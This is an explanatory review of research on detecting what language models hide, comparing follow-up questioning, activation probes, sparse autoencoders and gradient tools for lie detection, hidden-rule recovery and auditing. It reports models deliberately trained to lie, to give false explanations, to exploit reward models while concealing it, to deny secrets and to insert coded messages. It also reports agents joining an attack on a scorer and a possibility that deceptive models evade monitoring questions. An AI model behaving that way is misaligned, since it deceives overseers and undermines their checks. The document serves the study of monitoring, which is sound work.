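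Researchers could separate these motives by putting new copies of the model in the same situation, telling some of them exactly how the scorer worked, and seeing whether fewer of those joined the attack. But about 95 percent of the agents ran on an internal OpenAI model that METR could not query. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, and said that its own researchers could not use it either.

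## Can answers to a few questions predict as much as activations?

A model's answers can help predict its behaviour even when they are untrue, provided the model answers differently when it is lying or mistaken than when it is not. A researcher can ask a fixed set of questions and train a classifier on the replies, without assuming the replies are true. The method suits yes-or-no targets, such as whether an answer is correct, a statement is a lie or a text contains a threat. Probes predict the same targets from activations, so researchers can compare the two methods directly.

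### Turning questions into a predictor

Suppose a researcher wants to predict which of a model's answers to quiz questions are correct. After each answer, the researcher adds a follow-up question, such as "Are you confident in your answer?", and records the probability that the model's next token is "yes" rather than "no". The researcher then replaces the follow-up question with another, so that no reply can influence the next. With d follow-up questions, each quiz answer has d probabilities, z_1 to z_d.

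The researcher does this for a few hundred quiz answers already marked right or wrong, then fits a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + β_1z_1 + … + β_dz_d)))

Here p is the predicted probability that the quiz answer is correct. Fitting finds the constant b and the weights β that make the known results most likely. Suppose b is −1 and there are two follow-up questions, one about confidence with weight 3 and one about whether another answer could be right with weight −2. If the model says yes to them with probabilities 0.9 and 0.2, the sum is 1.3 and p is 0.79. With probabilities 0.6 and 0.7, p is 0.35.

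The replies can be useful for prediction even if they aren't honest. A model might assign a probability of 0.99 to saying it is confident when its answer is right, and 0.93 when its answer is wrong. The reply itself would be useless because the model would almost always say it is confident, but the probability would still distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

Most studies score such predictors by their AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A predictor with a high AUC can still miss many wrong answers if it must rarely flag right ones. For example, if the scores for right and wrong answers follow normal distributions with equal spread, a predictor that falsely flags 1 percent of right answers catches half of the wrong ones at an AUC of 0.95 and about 6 percent at an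 AUC of 0.71.

### Detecting lies with unrelated questions

Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023) built an early predictor of this kind in *How to Catch an AI Liar*. They instructed GPT-3.5 to lie, and counted a false answer as a lie only if the model got the same question right under ordinary prompts. They then asked it 48 yes-or-no questions unrelated to the lie. Of these, 24 were about lying in general, 10 were about simple facts, and 14 had no clear answer, including one in a made-up language.

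Asking GPT-3.5 "Did you just lie?" didn't work, because it never admitted to lying. But a logistic regression on the 48 replies separated lies from true answers almost perfectly, even on topics absent from the regression's training data. Without retraining, it also scored between 0.94 and 1.00 on four versions of GPT-3 fine-tuned to lie. Those models' prompts contained no instruction to lie, so the detector can't have relied only on traces of such an instruction.

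The question-based detector seems to pick up whether a model is likely to keep lying more than whether it has lied. Its score correlated at 0.84 to 0.96 with the model's probability of lying in later replies. It gave false alarms when a model had been told to lie but had not yet done so, and it missed lies when the model was then told to be truthful. This may be why it did worse on lies told for a particular purpose. In role-plays such as selling a pet with health problems, the AUC was 0.76. When models agreed with a wrong answer the user had suggested, it was 0.42, which is worse than guessing. Using the probabilities of "yes" and "no" instead of the replies raised that AUC to 0.74.

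### Predicting a model's mistakes

Sam, Finzi and Kolter (2025), in *Predicting the Performance of Black-box Language Models with Follow-up Queries*, trained the same kind of classifier on answers and on activations, using Llama 3 models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. One linear classifier used the replies to about 50 follow-up questions, most of them written by GPT-4. It also used the model's confidence before and after answering and, where the task had a fixed set of options, the probability of each option. The other classifier used the model's activations at the last token. These are the AUCs for predicting whether the largest model was right:

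| Task | About 50 questions | One question about confidence | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (general knowledge) | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.96 | 0.61 | 0.95 |
| HaluEval (spotting invented answers) | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| WinoGrande (resolving ambiguous references) | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
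| DHate (recognising hate speech) | 0.79 | 0.45 | 1.00 |

Across the three models and seven tasks, the questions predicted better than the activations in 12 of 21 comparisons. These included all six on Natural Questions and SQuAD, where the model writes its own answer instead of choosing from a list. In those six, even the single question about confidence predicted better than the activations.

Answers can predict better than activations, even though the model computes its answers from activations. A follow-up question makes the model do further computation, and the result may not have been in the activations before the question. Predicting from answers also takes only about 50 weights, which are much easier to fit than the thousands that a probe needs.

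The activations predicted much better than the answers on hate speech. A probe may have an advantage there because it can learn from the labels to recognise hate speech itself, then flag cases where the model's verdict is different.

The questions worked less well on OpenAI's models. On Natural Questions, the AUC was 0.68 for both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, slightly lower than for methods that sample several answers and check how well they agree. These models' activations were unavailable for comparison. Follow-up questions were much better at detecting whether either model had a secret instruction to put bugs in its code, with accuracies of 99 and 100 percent.

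### Asking a question, then using a probe

In *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) at OpenAI compared questioning an earlier version of GPT-4o with probing its activations. The tasks were to detect harassment, detect violence, spot factual mistakes in the model's own answers, and tell positive film reviews from negative ones.

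One method asked the model a question, such as whether a passage contained violence, and compared its scores for "Yes" and "No". An ordinary probe used the activations at the passage's last token, with no question. An SAE probe used each feature's highest value anywhere in the passage, keeping only the 1,000 features that differed most between the two classes. The last method also asked the question, but ignored the reply and trained a probe on the activations at the point where the model was about to answer.

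Asking worked well without any labelled examples. With a few examples, the combined method was generally the best, beating both asking and an ordinary probe. With plenty of examples, the SAE probe was about as good as the combined method, and ordinary probes could also beat asking.

The combination makes sense because a yes-or-no answer is much like a probe. In the scoring formula s_i = w_i · h, the difference between the scores for "Yes" and "No" is (w_yes − w_no) · h, a weighted sum of the final activations. The model's general training fixed those weights. The combined method fits new weights to the task and uses an earlier layer, about three quarters of the way through the model. It keeps the question because the question makes the model gather the relevant information at the last token. Adding the yes-or-no answer to this probe did not substantially improve it, presumably because the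 activations already contained that information.

All the probes detected factual mistakes much better than asking the model did, whereas Sam and colleagues found that answers to questions were more predictive than activations on similar tasks. One reason may be that OpenAI used a single question and didn't fit any weights. Its quiz questions also came from a set chosen to be hard for GPT-4o, so the model's confidence may have been a poor predictor of its mistakes. Tillman and Mossing think they probably underestimated how well asking works, because they put little effort into the wording and did not let the model reason before it answered. They add that a much smaller model, fine-tuned for content moderation, did as well as their best methods or slightly better.

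The methods have different costs:

| Method | Labelled examples | Computing in advance | Extra computing for each text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking | None | None | Processing the text again with a question |
| Ordinary probe | Many | Very little | Almost none |
| SAE probe | Many | Training an SAE on about 144 billion tokens | A little |
| Question and probe | Few | Very little | Processing the text again with a question |

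Checking a text for many things takes less compute when the question comes after the text, because the model processes the text once and only the short question has to change. Asking only after the text worked almost as well as mentioning the topic both before and after it.

### Do SAE features make better probes?

Researchers had hoped that SAE features would improve probes, especially when data are scarce, because each feature is supposed to stand for one concept. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this on 113 data sets, with tasks such as recognising front-page headlines and ungrammatical sentences. They imagined a practitioner who trains several kinds of ordinary probe and keeps the one that does best on validation data. They then tested the incremental validity of SAE probes by measuring whether adding them to the practitioner's options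 improved the final test results.

With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 data sets, and the average result became slightly worse. SAE probes also didn't improve the average result when examples were few or one class was much rarer than the other.

SAE probes can look better when they are compared with a weak baseline. When every method used only the last token, SAE probes won on 2.2 percent of the data sets. This rose to 19.6 percent when SAE probes could use each feature's highest value across the whole text while ordinary probes still used only the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues added ordinary probes that learned how much weight to give each token, the figure fell to 8.7 percent. In OpenAI's study, the probes on raw activations used either the last token or the highest value of each activation, and taking the highest value works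 badly without an SAE. This may partly explain why SAEs did better there.

At Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues got a similar result in 2025 when they tried to detect harmful requests. Their test included new jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's refusals) and harmless prompts that looked dangerous. An ordinary linear probe was almost perfect, even on these. A single SAE feature could not fit the training data. A probe with about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse on the new prompts. Training the SAE further on conversations closed only about half the gap. Linear probes also did worse on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations than on the activations themselves, so the SAE was probably losing relevant information. The team then made SAE research a lower priority.

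Results from 2026 mostly agree. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) uses artificial activations built from known features, so the correct answers are certain. Ordinary probes scored 0.974 at detecting these features and the best SAE scored about 0.88, on a scale that combines missed cases and false alarms. The new design in *Shaped SAEs* (2026) beat earlier SAEs on one standard benchmark, but only marginally on the 113 data sets of Kantamneni and colleagues.

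*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares a normal SAE with one whose feature directions stayed frozen during training. Probes using five features scored 0.85 on the normal SAE and 0.77 on the frozen one. Learning the directions helped, but a probe can do fairly well even on an SAE that hasn't learned the model's own concepts.

Some studies still favour SAEs for classification. According to *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), these findings do not necessarily contradict the negative results, because the studies use different baselines and different ways of choosing features and combining tokens.

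### AxBench

In an ordinary probing task, the researcher has labelled examples and can use them to choose features. SAEs are appealing because someone can instead look up a feature by its description and use it immediately. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested SAEs in this way on 500 concepts and two Gemma models. For each concept, another language model wrote 144 training texts and about 72 test texts, some containing the concept and some not. Some of the test texts were deliberately misleading, for example using a related word in a different sense.

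| Method of detecting a concept | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Class-average probe | 0.942 |
| Fitted linear probe | 0.940 |
| Asking a language model to rate the text | 0.929 |
| SAE feature chosen using the training texts | 0.917 |
| Counting words | 0.914 |
| SAE feature chosen by its description | 0.695 |

The class-average probe did as well as the fitted one, as the theory of crude linear models would suggest with 144 examples and thousands of activations. The SAE feature's poor result was mostly a labelling problem, since choosing a feature by its performance on the training texts raised the score from 0.695 to 0.917. But that requires labelled examples, which can be used to train a better probe directly.

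Word counts did nearly as well as SAE features chosen in this way, so the task can't have required much understanding of a model. Any competent reader can answer the question by reading the text, and the language model that rated the texts was not the target model. It is harder for an outside reader to judge whether a target believes what it has just written, so these results provide little evidence about how well questioning would detect lies.

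Wu and colleagues also tried to make the models mention each concept while still following the user's instructions in fluent English. On a scale from 0 to 2, prompting scored 0.894, a steering vector computed from class averages scored 0.239, and SAE features scored 0.165. Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, also found that prompting worked better than changing a model's internals, which often made the text less coherent.

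In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) partly overturn the result for SAEs. They chose and labelled features by comparing them with the tags that users had given to posts on the Stack Exchange forums. On several forums, steering with these features came close to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs relatively little compute and had scored 0.615 in the original study. Steering still did worse than prompting, but Jørgensen and Hansen point out that prompting has an advantage because developers train models to follow prompts.

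### The cost of each query

A model with 8 billion parameters performs roughly 16 billion arithmetic operations per token. A linear probe on 4,096 activations takes about 8,000, or one two-millionth as many. A company can therefore run hundreds of probes on every conversation without prompting the model again or having it generate more text.

Follow-up questions take more computation, though the model produces only one token per answer and can handle the questions in parallel. In a test by Sam and colleagues with the 8-billion-parameter Llama, about 50 questions took 0.89 seconds per example and gave an AUC of 0.95. With five to ten questions, the AUC was still about 0.90 and the time fell to 0.17 seconds. If a company's service doesn't reveal probabilities, the user has to estimate each one by asking the same question repeatedly. In another test, on GPT-3.5, estimating probabilities this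 way lowered the AUC by less than 0.02, but it multiplies the number of queries.

Probes therefore suit constant monitoring for a familiar problem, while asking the model suits new or occasional problems that have no labelled examples. A predictor built from 50 questions needs labelled examples, as a probe does, and extra queries, as asking does. An ordinary probe also gives the model no sign that it is being monitored, whereas Tillman and Mossing warn that a monitoring question might prompt a deceptive model to hide its deception.

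The labelled examples can be hard to find if the behaviour is rare. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes to detect spam and dishonest answers using one to ten positive examples. Adding hundreds or thousands of negative examples, which are usually easy to get, raised the AUC by about 0.05 on average. Doubling the number of positive examples with spam written by a language model helped about as much as doubling it with real spam. Increasing the number 10 or 20 times this way made the probes worse, perhaps because they began to learn the language model's style.

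### When the new data are different

Both kinds of predictor learn whatever separates the classes in the training data, which may not be what the researcher had in mind. One of Kantamneni and colleagues' tasks was to tell AI-written text from human text. The AI text was more likely to end in a full stop and the human text in a space, so a probe could do well by learning to detect the final character. In another task, an SAE feature detected the phrase "living room" in English with an AUC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the texts into French, the AUC fell to 0.64 because the feature did not respond to the French phrase.

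Sam and colleagues tested how well their predictors for the largest Llama model transferred between tasks. When trained on SQuAD and tested on Natural Questions, the predictor that used answers to follow-up questions had an AUC of 0.90, and the probe that used activations had an AUC of 0.49. In the other direction, the figures were 0.79 and 0.50. The probe had learned nothing that transferred, but much of the questions' advantage came from the one about confidence. Without any fitted weights, that question alone had an AUC of 0.80 on Natural Questions and 0.78 on SQuAD, so the other questions added almost nothing when the new task was SQuAD.

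Smith and colleagues' results with new jailbreaks show that probes do not always fail in this way. Asking a question first may also help. Tillman and Mossing trained probes on English and tested them on other languages, and also tested how well probes transfer between conversations and other texts. In four tests, the combined method did at least as well on the new data as an ordinary probe that had similar results on the old data. SAE probes did worse than ordinary ones in two of the four.

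AUC can hide another kind of failure, because it measures only how well a predictor ranks cases. Suppose a lie detector gives scores of about 0.1 to true statements and 0.4 to lies in its training data, and the researcher sets the threshold at 0.25. If the scores in a new setting are 0.5 for true statements and 0.8 for lies, the AUC is still perfect, but the detector classifies every statement as a lie. Pacchiardi and colleagues found that some of their tests needed a different threshold from the others, and choosing it required labelled examples from the new setting.

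## What do tests with a known decision rule show?

When nobody knows what rule a model follows, or how much of the rule it would reveal if asked, it is hard to tell whether its internals contain extra information. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) controlled both in *Pando*. They trained 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules. They also trained a third of the copies to explain their decisions truthfully and a third to explain them falsely. The rest received no training in explanation.

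### A hidden rule and ten examples

Each copy makes one kind of decision: whether to buy a car, whether to watch a film, or whether a request to an AI system violates policy. Every input describes ten fields, five with two possible values and five with numeric values. The hidden rule is a decision tree, a series of tests in which each result determines the next. Its depth, the number of tests before the decision, ranges from one to four.

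The paper illustrates this with a depth-3 tree for policy violations, which tests the level of oversight, whether logging is on and the estimated risk. Suppose an unauthorised user with a trust score of 22 makes a request with a complexity of 85 out of 100 and a risk of 90. Oversight is low, logging is off and the risk is above 70, so the tree's output is "yes". The user's authorisation and trust score look relevant but have no effect.

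Both kinds of copy would answer "yes". A copy trained to be truthful would cite the oversight, the logging and the risk, while one trained to explain falsely would cite the user's authorisation, the trust score and the complexity. Zhong and colleagues took the false reasons from a second tree that shared no fields with the real one. They trained each copy on 100,000 examples in about 1,000 wordings, and kept only copies that followed their rule on more than 95 percent of new inputs.

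To compare methods, the researchers gave GPT-5.1 each copy's decisions on ten randomly chosen inputs, either alone or with the output of one tool. GPT-5.1 wrote down its guess at the rule, and GPT-4.1 applied that guess to 90 other inputs. The score is the percentage of these predictions that matched the copy's decisions.

One of the methods was to ask the copy. The researchers prefilled its answer with its decision and the word "because", then let the copy write ten more tokens. Every method used the same ten inputs, so none could look better just because it used more examples of the copy's behaviour.

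### The elicitation confounder

Suppose an auditor with an SAE finds a model's hidden rule more often than an auditor without one. If the model would have stated the rule when asked a good question, the comparison shows only that the auditor without the SAE asked badly. Zhong and colleagues call this problem the elicitation confounder. It arises when better questioning would also have produced the apparent gain from using the model's internals.

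They also prove a limit on how much a tool can add. Let D be the ten inputs with the copy's decisions, V its verbal explanations and W the tool's output. X is a new input and Y is the copy's decision on it. Acc\* is the highest accuracy that any predictor could reach with the information in brackets, together with X. Proposition 2.1 states that

0 ≤ Acc\*(D, V, W) − Acc\*(D, V) ≤ √(½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X))

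The last term, I, is the conditional mutual information. It measures how much, on average, the tool's output reduces uncertainty about the decision for someone who already has the examples, the explanations and the new input.

The gain can't be negative, because an ideal predictor could ignore the tool. It also has an upper limit. Let η be the probability of "yes" given D, V and X. The best predictor chooses the more likely answer, so it is right with probability η or 1 − η, whichever is larger. The tool's output changes η, and accuracy can't rise by more than the average size of this change. Pinsker's inequality limits that average, because a small amount of information can't change probabilities very much.

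If "yes" and "no" are equally likely without the tool, and its output always moves the probability of "yes" to either 75 or 25 percent, the best accuracy rises from 50 to 75 percent. The tool has supplied 0.13 units of information (using natural logarithms), so the limit on the gain is √0.065, or 25.6 points, just above the actual gain of 25. But if the tool moves the probability from 90 percent to either 80 or 100, the best guess is always "yes", so accuracy stays at 90 percent even though the limit is 19 points.

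If the explanations state the whole rule, they leave no uncertainty about the decision, so I is zero and no tool can help. But the proposition is about a fixed set of explanations. A tool may improve on the explanations a researcher happened to get and still add nothing to those a better question would have produced.

### Asking against looking inside

These are the average percentages of correct predictions for each kind of training:

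| Information given with the ten examples | Truthful explanations | No explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| The copy's answer when asked why | 81.8 | 76.4 | 73.1 |
| RelP (a form of gradient attribution) | 79.4 | 79.7 | 78.7 |
| Ordinary gradient attribution | 75.8 | 77.9 | 77.6 |
| Nothing | 73.0 | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| SAE features | 72.0 | 74.9 | 74.9 |
| Logit lens | 72.8 | 74.6 | 75.5 |
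| Circuit tracing | 70.7 | 73.3 | 75.5 |

When the copies explained themselves truthfully, asking scored 2.4 points higher than RelP, the best of the internal methods. Treating the two averages as independent gives a 90 percent confidence interval of about −0.4 to 5.2 points for this difference, so asking was at worst slightly less accurate. A study that left out asking would have reported that RelP beat the examples alone by 6.4 points, which is an example of the elicitation confounder.

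Asking the model might have done even better with longer answers, because ten tokens are probably too few to state three or four conditions. Each answer also explains only one path through the tree.

With false explanations, asking did worse than using the examples alone, while RelP did 3.7 points better. Some of the false reasons misled GPT-5.1, whose rules mentioned fields from the false explanations at a rate of 21.8 percent, compared with 15.2 percent expected by chance. Its accuracy fell by only 1.9 points, perhaps because it could check the explanations against ten real decisions.

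When GPT-5.1 received output from SAE features, the logit lens or circuit tracing along with the examples, it scored between 2.3 points lower and 0.5 points higher than with the examples alone. Unlike an ideal predictor, GPT-5.1 can become less accurate when given more information. The circuit tracing output was so long that the researchers had to cut it to about 200,000 tokens.

RelP's advantage looks smaller beside another baseline. Zhong and colleagues wrote a program that generated 200,000 random trees, discarded those that conflicted with the ten examples and let the rest vote. It used neither the model's internals nor a language model, and it scored 78.5 percent on copies with false explanations, almost the same as RelP. The program had an unfair advantage because it was built on the fact that the rule was a tree. Its success still shows that GPT-5.1 did not make full use of the examples,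 and some of RelP's gain may only have made up for that.

### Why most of the tools did not help

Ordinary gradient attribution scores each token t by the length of the gradient

‖∂(s_yes − s_no) / ∂e_t‖

where s_yes and s_no are the model's scores for the two answers and e_t is the list of numbers that represents token t when it enters the model. Adding up the scores for the tokens in a field gives the field's importance. If the model ignores the colour of a car, a small change to the word "black" should barely affect the answer, so colour gets a low score. RelP uses different rules to pass these scores back through the layers.

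One copy's rule was to buy a car only if it was used. For a used white BMW, RelP gave the car's condition a score of 7.85, its price 6.82 and its colour 0.91. The logit lens showed "yes" becoming likely about halfway through the model, but GPT-5.1 already had that answer. In the last layer, the SAE feature with the strongest effect had the label "terms related to artistic or cultural expressions".

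To find out what the tools were measuring, Zhong and colleagues took the importance scores for the five two-valued fields in 80 car-buying copies. They calculated how much of the variation in these scores depended on which field it was, and how much more they could explain by knowing whether the field was in the copy's rule:

| Method | Explained by which field it is | Added by whether it is in the rule |
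|---|---|---|
| RelP | 3.4% | 55.5% |
| Ordinary gradient attribution | 5.3% | 19.0% |
| Logit lens | 46.8% | 2.3% |
| SAE features, most active | 10.2% | 2.1% |
| SAE features, chosen by gradient | 0.5% | 0.1% |

The logit lens tended to score certain fields higher than others, whatever rule the copy followed. SAE features for car brands activated because the text mentioned a BMW, whether or not the brand affected the decision. Across all ten fields, RelP distinguished relevant from irrelevant fields with an average AUC of 0.90, compared with 0.85 for ordinary gradients, while the SAE scores were no better than guessing.

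This is weaker evidence against the SAE features themselves than against the features as labelled. The researchers scored a field by looking for features whose descriptions mentioned it, so they would have missed a useful feature with a poor description. They also used SAEs that Google DeepMind had trained on the original Gemma rather than on the altered copies. Mixing general text into the copies' training might have kept their activations closer to the original's, but even then the SAE results were not clearly better than those from examples alone.

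### More examples and deeper trees

RelP helped most when there were few examples. With three, it beat the examples alone by about 10 points on copies with false explanations or none. The gap narrowed as the number of examples rose to 50, though the ranking of the methods stayed much the same.

Deeper trees made every method less accurate. On copies without explanations, RelP led by 2.2 points at depth 1, by about 6.5 at depths 2 and 3, and by 3.6 at depth 4, where it scored only 60.8 percent. A depth-4 tree has 16 possible paths, so ten examples leave at least six unseen. Ten yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 1,024 (2¹⁰) rules.

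RelP still helped GPT-5.1 work out which fields mattered in the deepest trees. With RelP, it scored 56.7 at depth 4 on a 100-point scale that penalises missed and wrongly named fields, compared with 34.0 with the examples alone. But to make predictions, GPT-5.1 also needed to know the thresholds and how the tests fitted together. RelP would therefore be more useful than the prediction scores suggest to an auditor who only wants to know whether a model takes the level of oversight into account.

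In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) examined 80 of the car-buying copies and found that some trees were simpler than their depth implied. Ten of the 20 depth-2 rules depended on only one field. A balanced depth-2 tree has four endings, and its two "yes" endings can be arranged in six ways. In two of these arrangements, both "yes" endings are on the same side of the first test, so the second test changes nothing.

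Wang and colleagues also found that the best possible single-field rule matched an average of 70.5 percent of decisions for the 20 depth-4 copies, well above RelP's 60.8 percent for all depth-4 copies without explanations. Even with the best tool, GPT-5.1 usually missed a simple rule that would have predicted decisions better than its own rule did.

### How far the results apply

Gemma-2-2B is far smaller than the models that companies deploy, and a real tendency may not depend on ten clearly named fields. Such fields probably favour gradient attribution, because each one corresponds to particular words in the input. Zhong and colleagues argue that tools that fail in this easy setting are unlikely to succeed in a harder one, but a tool that succeeds here may lose its advantage there.

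An AI research agent also spent about 25 hours looking for better ways to use the internals. It tried 78 variants, including attention weights, probes and other SAE methods. The best scored 79.5 percent on copies with false explanations, compared with RelP's 78.7. Most of the agent's improvements came from combining gradients with better prompts and simple candidate rules, and it found no new source of information inside the model.

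How researchers train the copies can also affect the results. Wang and colleagues found that the 80 copies they examined, which had learned to give one-word answers, scored 86 percent as high as the original Gemma on a test of general conversation. When they trained new copies on the same rules using pairs of preferred and rejected answers, the score rose to about 94 percent. The logit lens tended to improve most on the copies that had recovered the most knowledge and conversational ability. On one rule, its accuracy rose from 56 to 76 percent. The accuracy of asking showed no such clear pattern. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) likewise found that the results of interpretability methods depend strongly on how researchers trained the model, even when the planted behaviour is equally strong.

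Individual results also vary by chance. When Wang and colleagues ran the RelP test five times on the same depth-3 copy, the scores ranged from 47 to 87 percent. Averages over 240 copies are much more reliable, but a researcher who tried a tool on a few models could easily reach the wrong conclusion.

The most important limit on questioning is that the agent could not choose its inputs. An auditor who could choose them would take one car, change each field in turn and see which changes reversed the decision. The auditor could also locate a price threshold between $5,000 and $100,000 to within $100 in ten questions, by repeatedly halving the range. Zhong and colleagues themselves used a black-box method to determine which fields mattered. They gave each field 10,000 new values while holding the others fixed, and counted it as relevant if the copy's decision changed more than 1 percent of the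 time.

### Auditing medical models with queries alone

A test from November 2026 gave the auditor much more freedom to ask questions. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained eight ordinary statistical models and small neural networks, not language models, to predict the outcomes of stroke patients from 25 facts recorded in a large trial. They made three copies of each model and planted one flaw in each copy. A flaw could make the model underestimate the risk for a group of patients, reverse the effect of a known risk factor, or add a sudden jump in risk at some age, blood pressure or delay in treatment.

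The auditor was GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI. It could write and run code that sent data on invented patients to a model and received the predicted log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of a bad outcome. It did not know which models had flaws, and the researchers fixed the scoring rules before the first audit.

GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 23 of 24 flawed models. It audited each model three times and got the same result each time. It missed the smallest reversal. A script the researchers wrote to look for these kinds of flaw found all 24. GPT-6 Astra didn't have the script, but its instructions named the three kinds of flaw, so the test doesn't show whether it would have found a kind that nobody had mentioned.

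It also reported many other problems. Of the 1,089 reports that a program could check, 60 percent failed a test set in advance. Most of the failed reports described something real that was too small to count or affected only some patients, but 15 percent of all the checkable reports described something the program could not find in the model. GPT-6 Astra reported at least one problem in 21 of the 24 audits of unflawed models. An auditor would need to check each report with further queries, though the planted flaw was nearly always first on the list.

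Liu and Yang also gave GPT-6 Astra the weights of two unflawed neural networks. With the weights, the formulas it wrote to imitate the networks explained 95.1 percent of the variation in their predictions, compared with 94.7 percent when it could only query them. The comparison was small and did not test whether having the weights helps with finding flaws.

The same researchers, Liu and Yang (2026), had made a fuller comparison earlier that month in *Computation, not weight access*, using simulated patients. They planted relationships in neural networks with up to 38,401 weights, such as a risk that rises only when two laboratory values are both high. With a tool for running code, GPT-6 Astra recovered the relationship in all 12 runs where it could only query the network and in all 27 where it also had the weights. In a network trained on records that omitted many deaths among women farmers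 over 65, it identified this group in all three runs under each condition.

The weights therefore had no measurable incremental validity, though the sample is small. Even if the 12 successes were independent, they would be compatible with a true success rate as low as 78 percent. The ability to run code clearly mattered. When GPT-6 Astra had to read the weights without running code, it found every planted relationship in networks with 353 weights, but in networks with 3,457 weights it found the one involving two laboratory values in only one of three runs.

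### Why queries were enough

The clinical models have few inputs, so an auditor can test them systematically. To find out whether two yes-or-no facts, a and b, interact, the auditor holds everything else fixed and calculates

f(1, 1) − f(1, 0) − f(0, 1) + f(0, 0)

where f(a, b) is the predicted log-odds. The result is zero if the effects of the two facts simply add up. Suppose that a model has 25 yes-or-no inputs and its log-odds depend only on single facts and pairs. Then 326 predictions describe it completely: one for a baseline patient, 25 with one fact changed and 300 with two facts changed. GPT-6 Astra typically ran code only 12 times in an audit, but each run could request predictions for many patients at once.

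Smoothness helps with numerical inputs. If the log-odds can change by at most 0.1 for each year of age, predictions five years apart are enough to estimate the log-odds at any age between them to within 0.25. A sudden jump breaks this assumption, but the auditor can still find one by checking every year. The exact numerical output also helps by showing small effects that a yes-or-no answer would hide. Liu and Yang suggest that the small number of inputs and the smoothness may have made their networks easier to describe.

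In a study by Nusrat and Nusrat, a language model had no tool for running code and could make only a limited number of queries. Questioning did worse than reading the weights. This fits the pattern in *Pando*, where gradients helped most when there were few examples.

A language model that accepts any text is much harder to cover with queries. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 125 trillion possible three-token phrases. If one of them triggers a hidden behaviour, a phrase with two of the three tokens right may have no effect, in which case the auditor can't find the trigger by getting gradually closer.

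## Which tools find behaviour that a model has been trained not to admit?

An auditor who can't try every prompt can ask the model what to look for. Training can make asking useless by teaching a model to behave oddly in some situations and deny it when asked. Since 2025, researchers have built dozens of such models to find out which tools still work. The ranking of the tools has changed several times, once because researchers rebuilt a tool that had done badly.

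### The 2025 auditing game

Developers often train language models with a reward model, a second model that scores answers in place of human raters. Reward models make mistakes, which a language model can learn to exploit. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to do this, then challenged four teams of researchers to find out what was wrong with it.

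Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the model was first trained on documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as a preference for recipes that include chocolate, but one was a bias against telling people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal that it was doing so. Its hidden objective was to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly.

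Three of the teams had the model's weights and its training data, and all three discovered the objective. They used SAEs, prompts designed to make the model reveal it, and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only talk to the model, and failed. That team lacked both the weights and the training data, so we can't tell from this game which kind of access mattered. According to Anthropic, the interpretability tools that succeeded in this game worked by helping auditors trace the odd behaviour back to the training data.

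Human teams can play the game only once, because they then know the answer. Trenton Bricken and colleagues therefore replaced them with AI agents, which can start fresh each time. The agents could win using an SAE trained on the same data as the model, but they failed when the SAE's training data left out the documents about the Oxford study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that the successful SAE was little more than a complicated way of searching for incriminating documents.

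### Models that keep a secret

Also in 2025, Bartosz Cywiński and colleagues trained three families of models to use a piece of knowledge while denying they had it. Models in one family, for example, answered as though they knew the user was a woman, but denied knowing this when asked. The researchers applied black-box and white-box methods to each family, then asked a language model to guess the secret from the results.

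Prefilling worked best on two of the three families. A model that has learned to deny something has mostly learned to start its answer with a denial, so it may not have been trained to continue an answer that already begins with an admission. On the third family, the logit lens and SAEs worked best. Three kinds of secret are enough to show that neither approach is always better, but too few to show which one an auditor should try first on a new model.

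### Fifty-six models with something to hide

Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench to compare tools on more behaviours. It includes 14, each planted in four models. Some, such as constant flattery, are obvious in most conversations, while others appear only in particular circumstances. In one, the model gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaves normally with everyone else. In another, the model adds coded messages about AI welfare only when its task appears to be producing artificial training data.

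All 56 models are versions of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 that play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4. For each behaviour, two of the four models learned from 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other two learned from 40,000 documents about fictional tests in which PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour.

Sheshadri and colleagues reported in March 2026 that, at first, the document-trained models confessed on about 51 percent of test prompts and the transcript-trained ones on about 9 percent. To stop this, the researchers collected conversations in which a model had confessed and had a language model rewrite the answers to remove the confessions. They trained half of the models to imitate the rewritten answers. They trained the other half with KTO, a method that also pushes a model away from bad examples, in this case the original confessions. After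 KTO, the document-trained models confessed on about 2 percent of test prompts and the transcript-trained ones on about 1 percent.

The auditor was an agent running Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the target and change the target's standing instructions, and in most tests it had one further tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submitted ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the run succeeded if any guess was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran this test 16 times for each target model and tool, for a total of 896 runs per tool.

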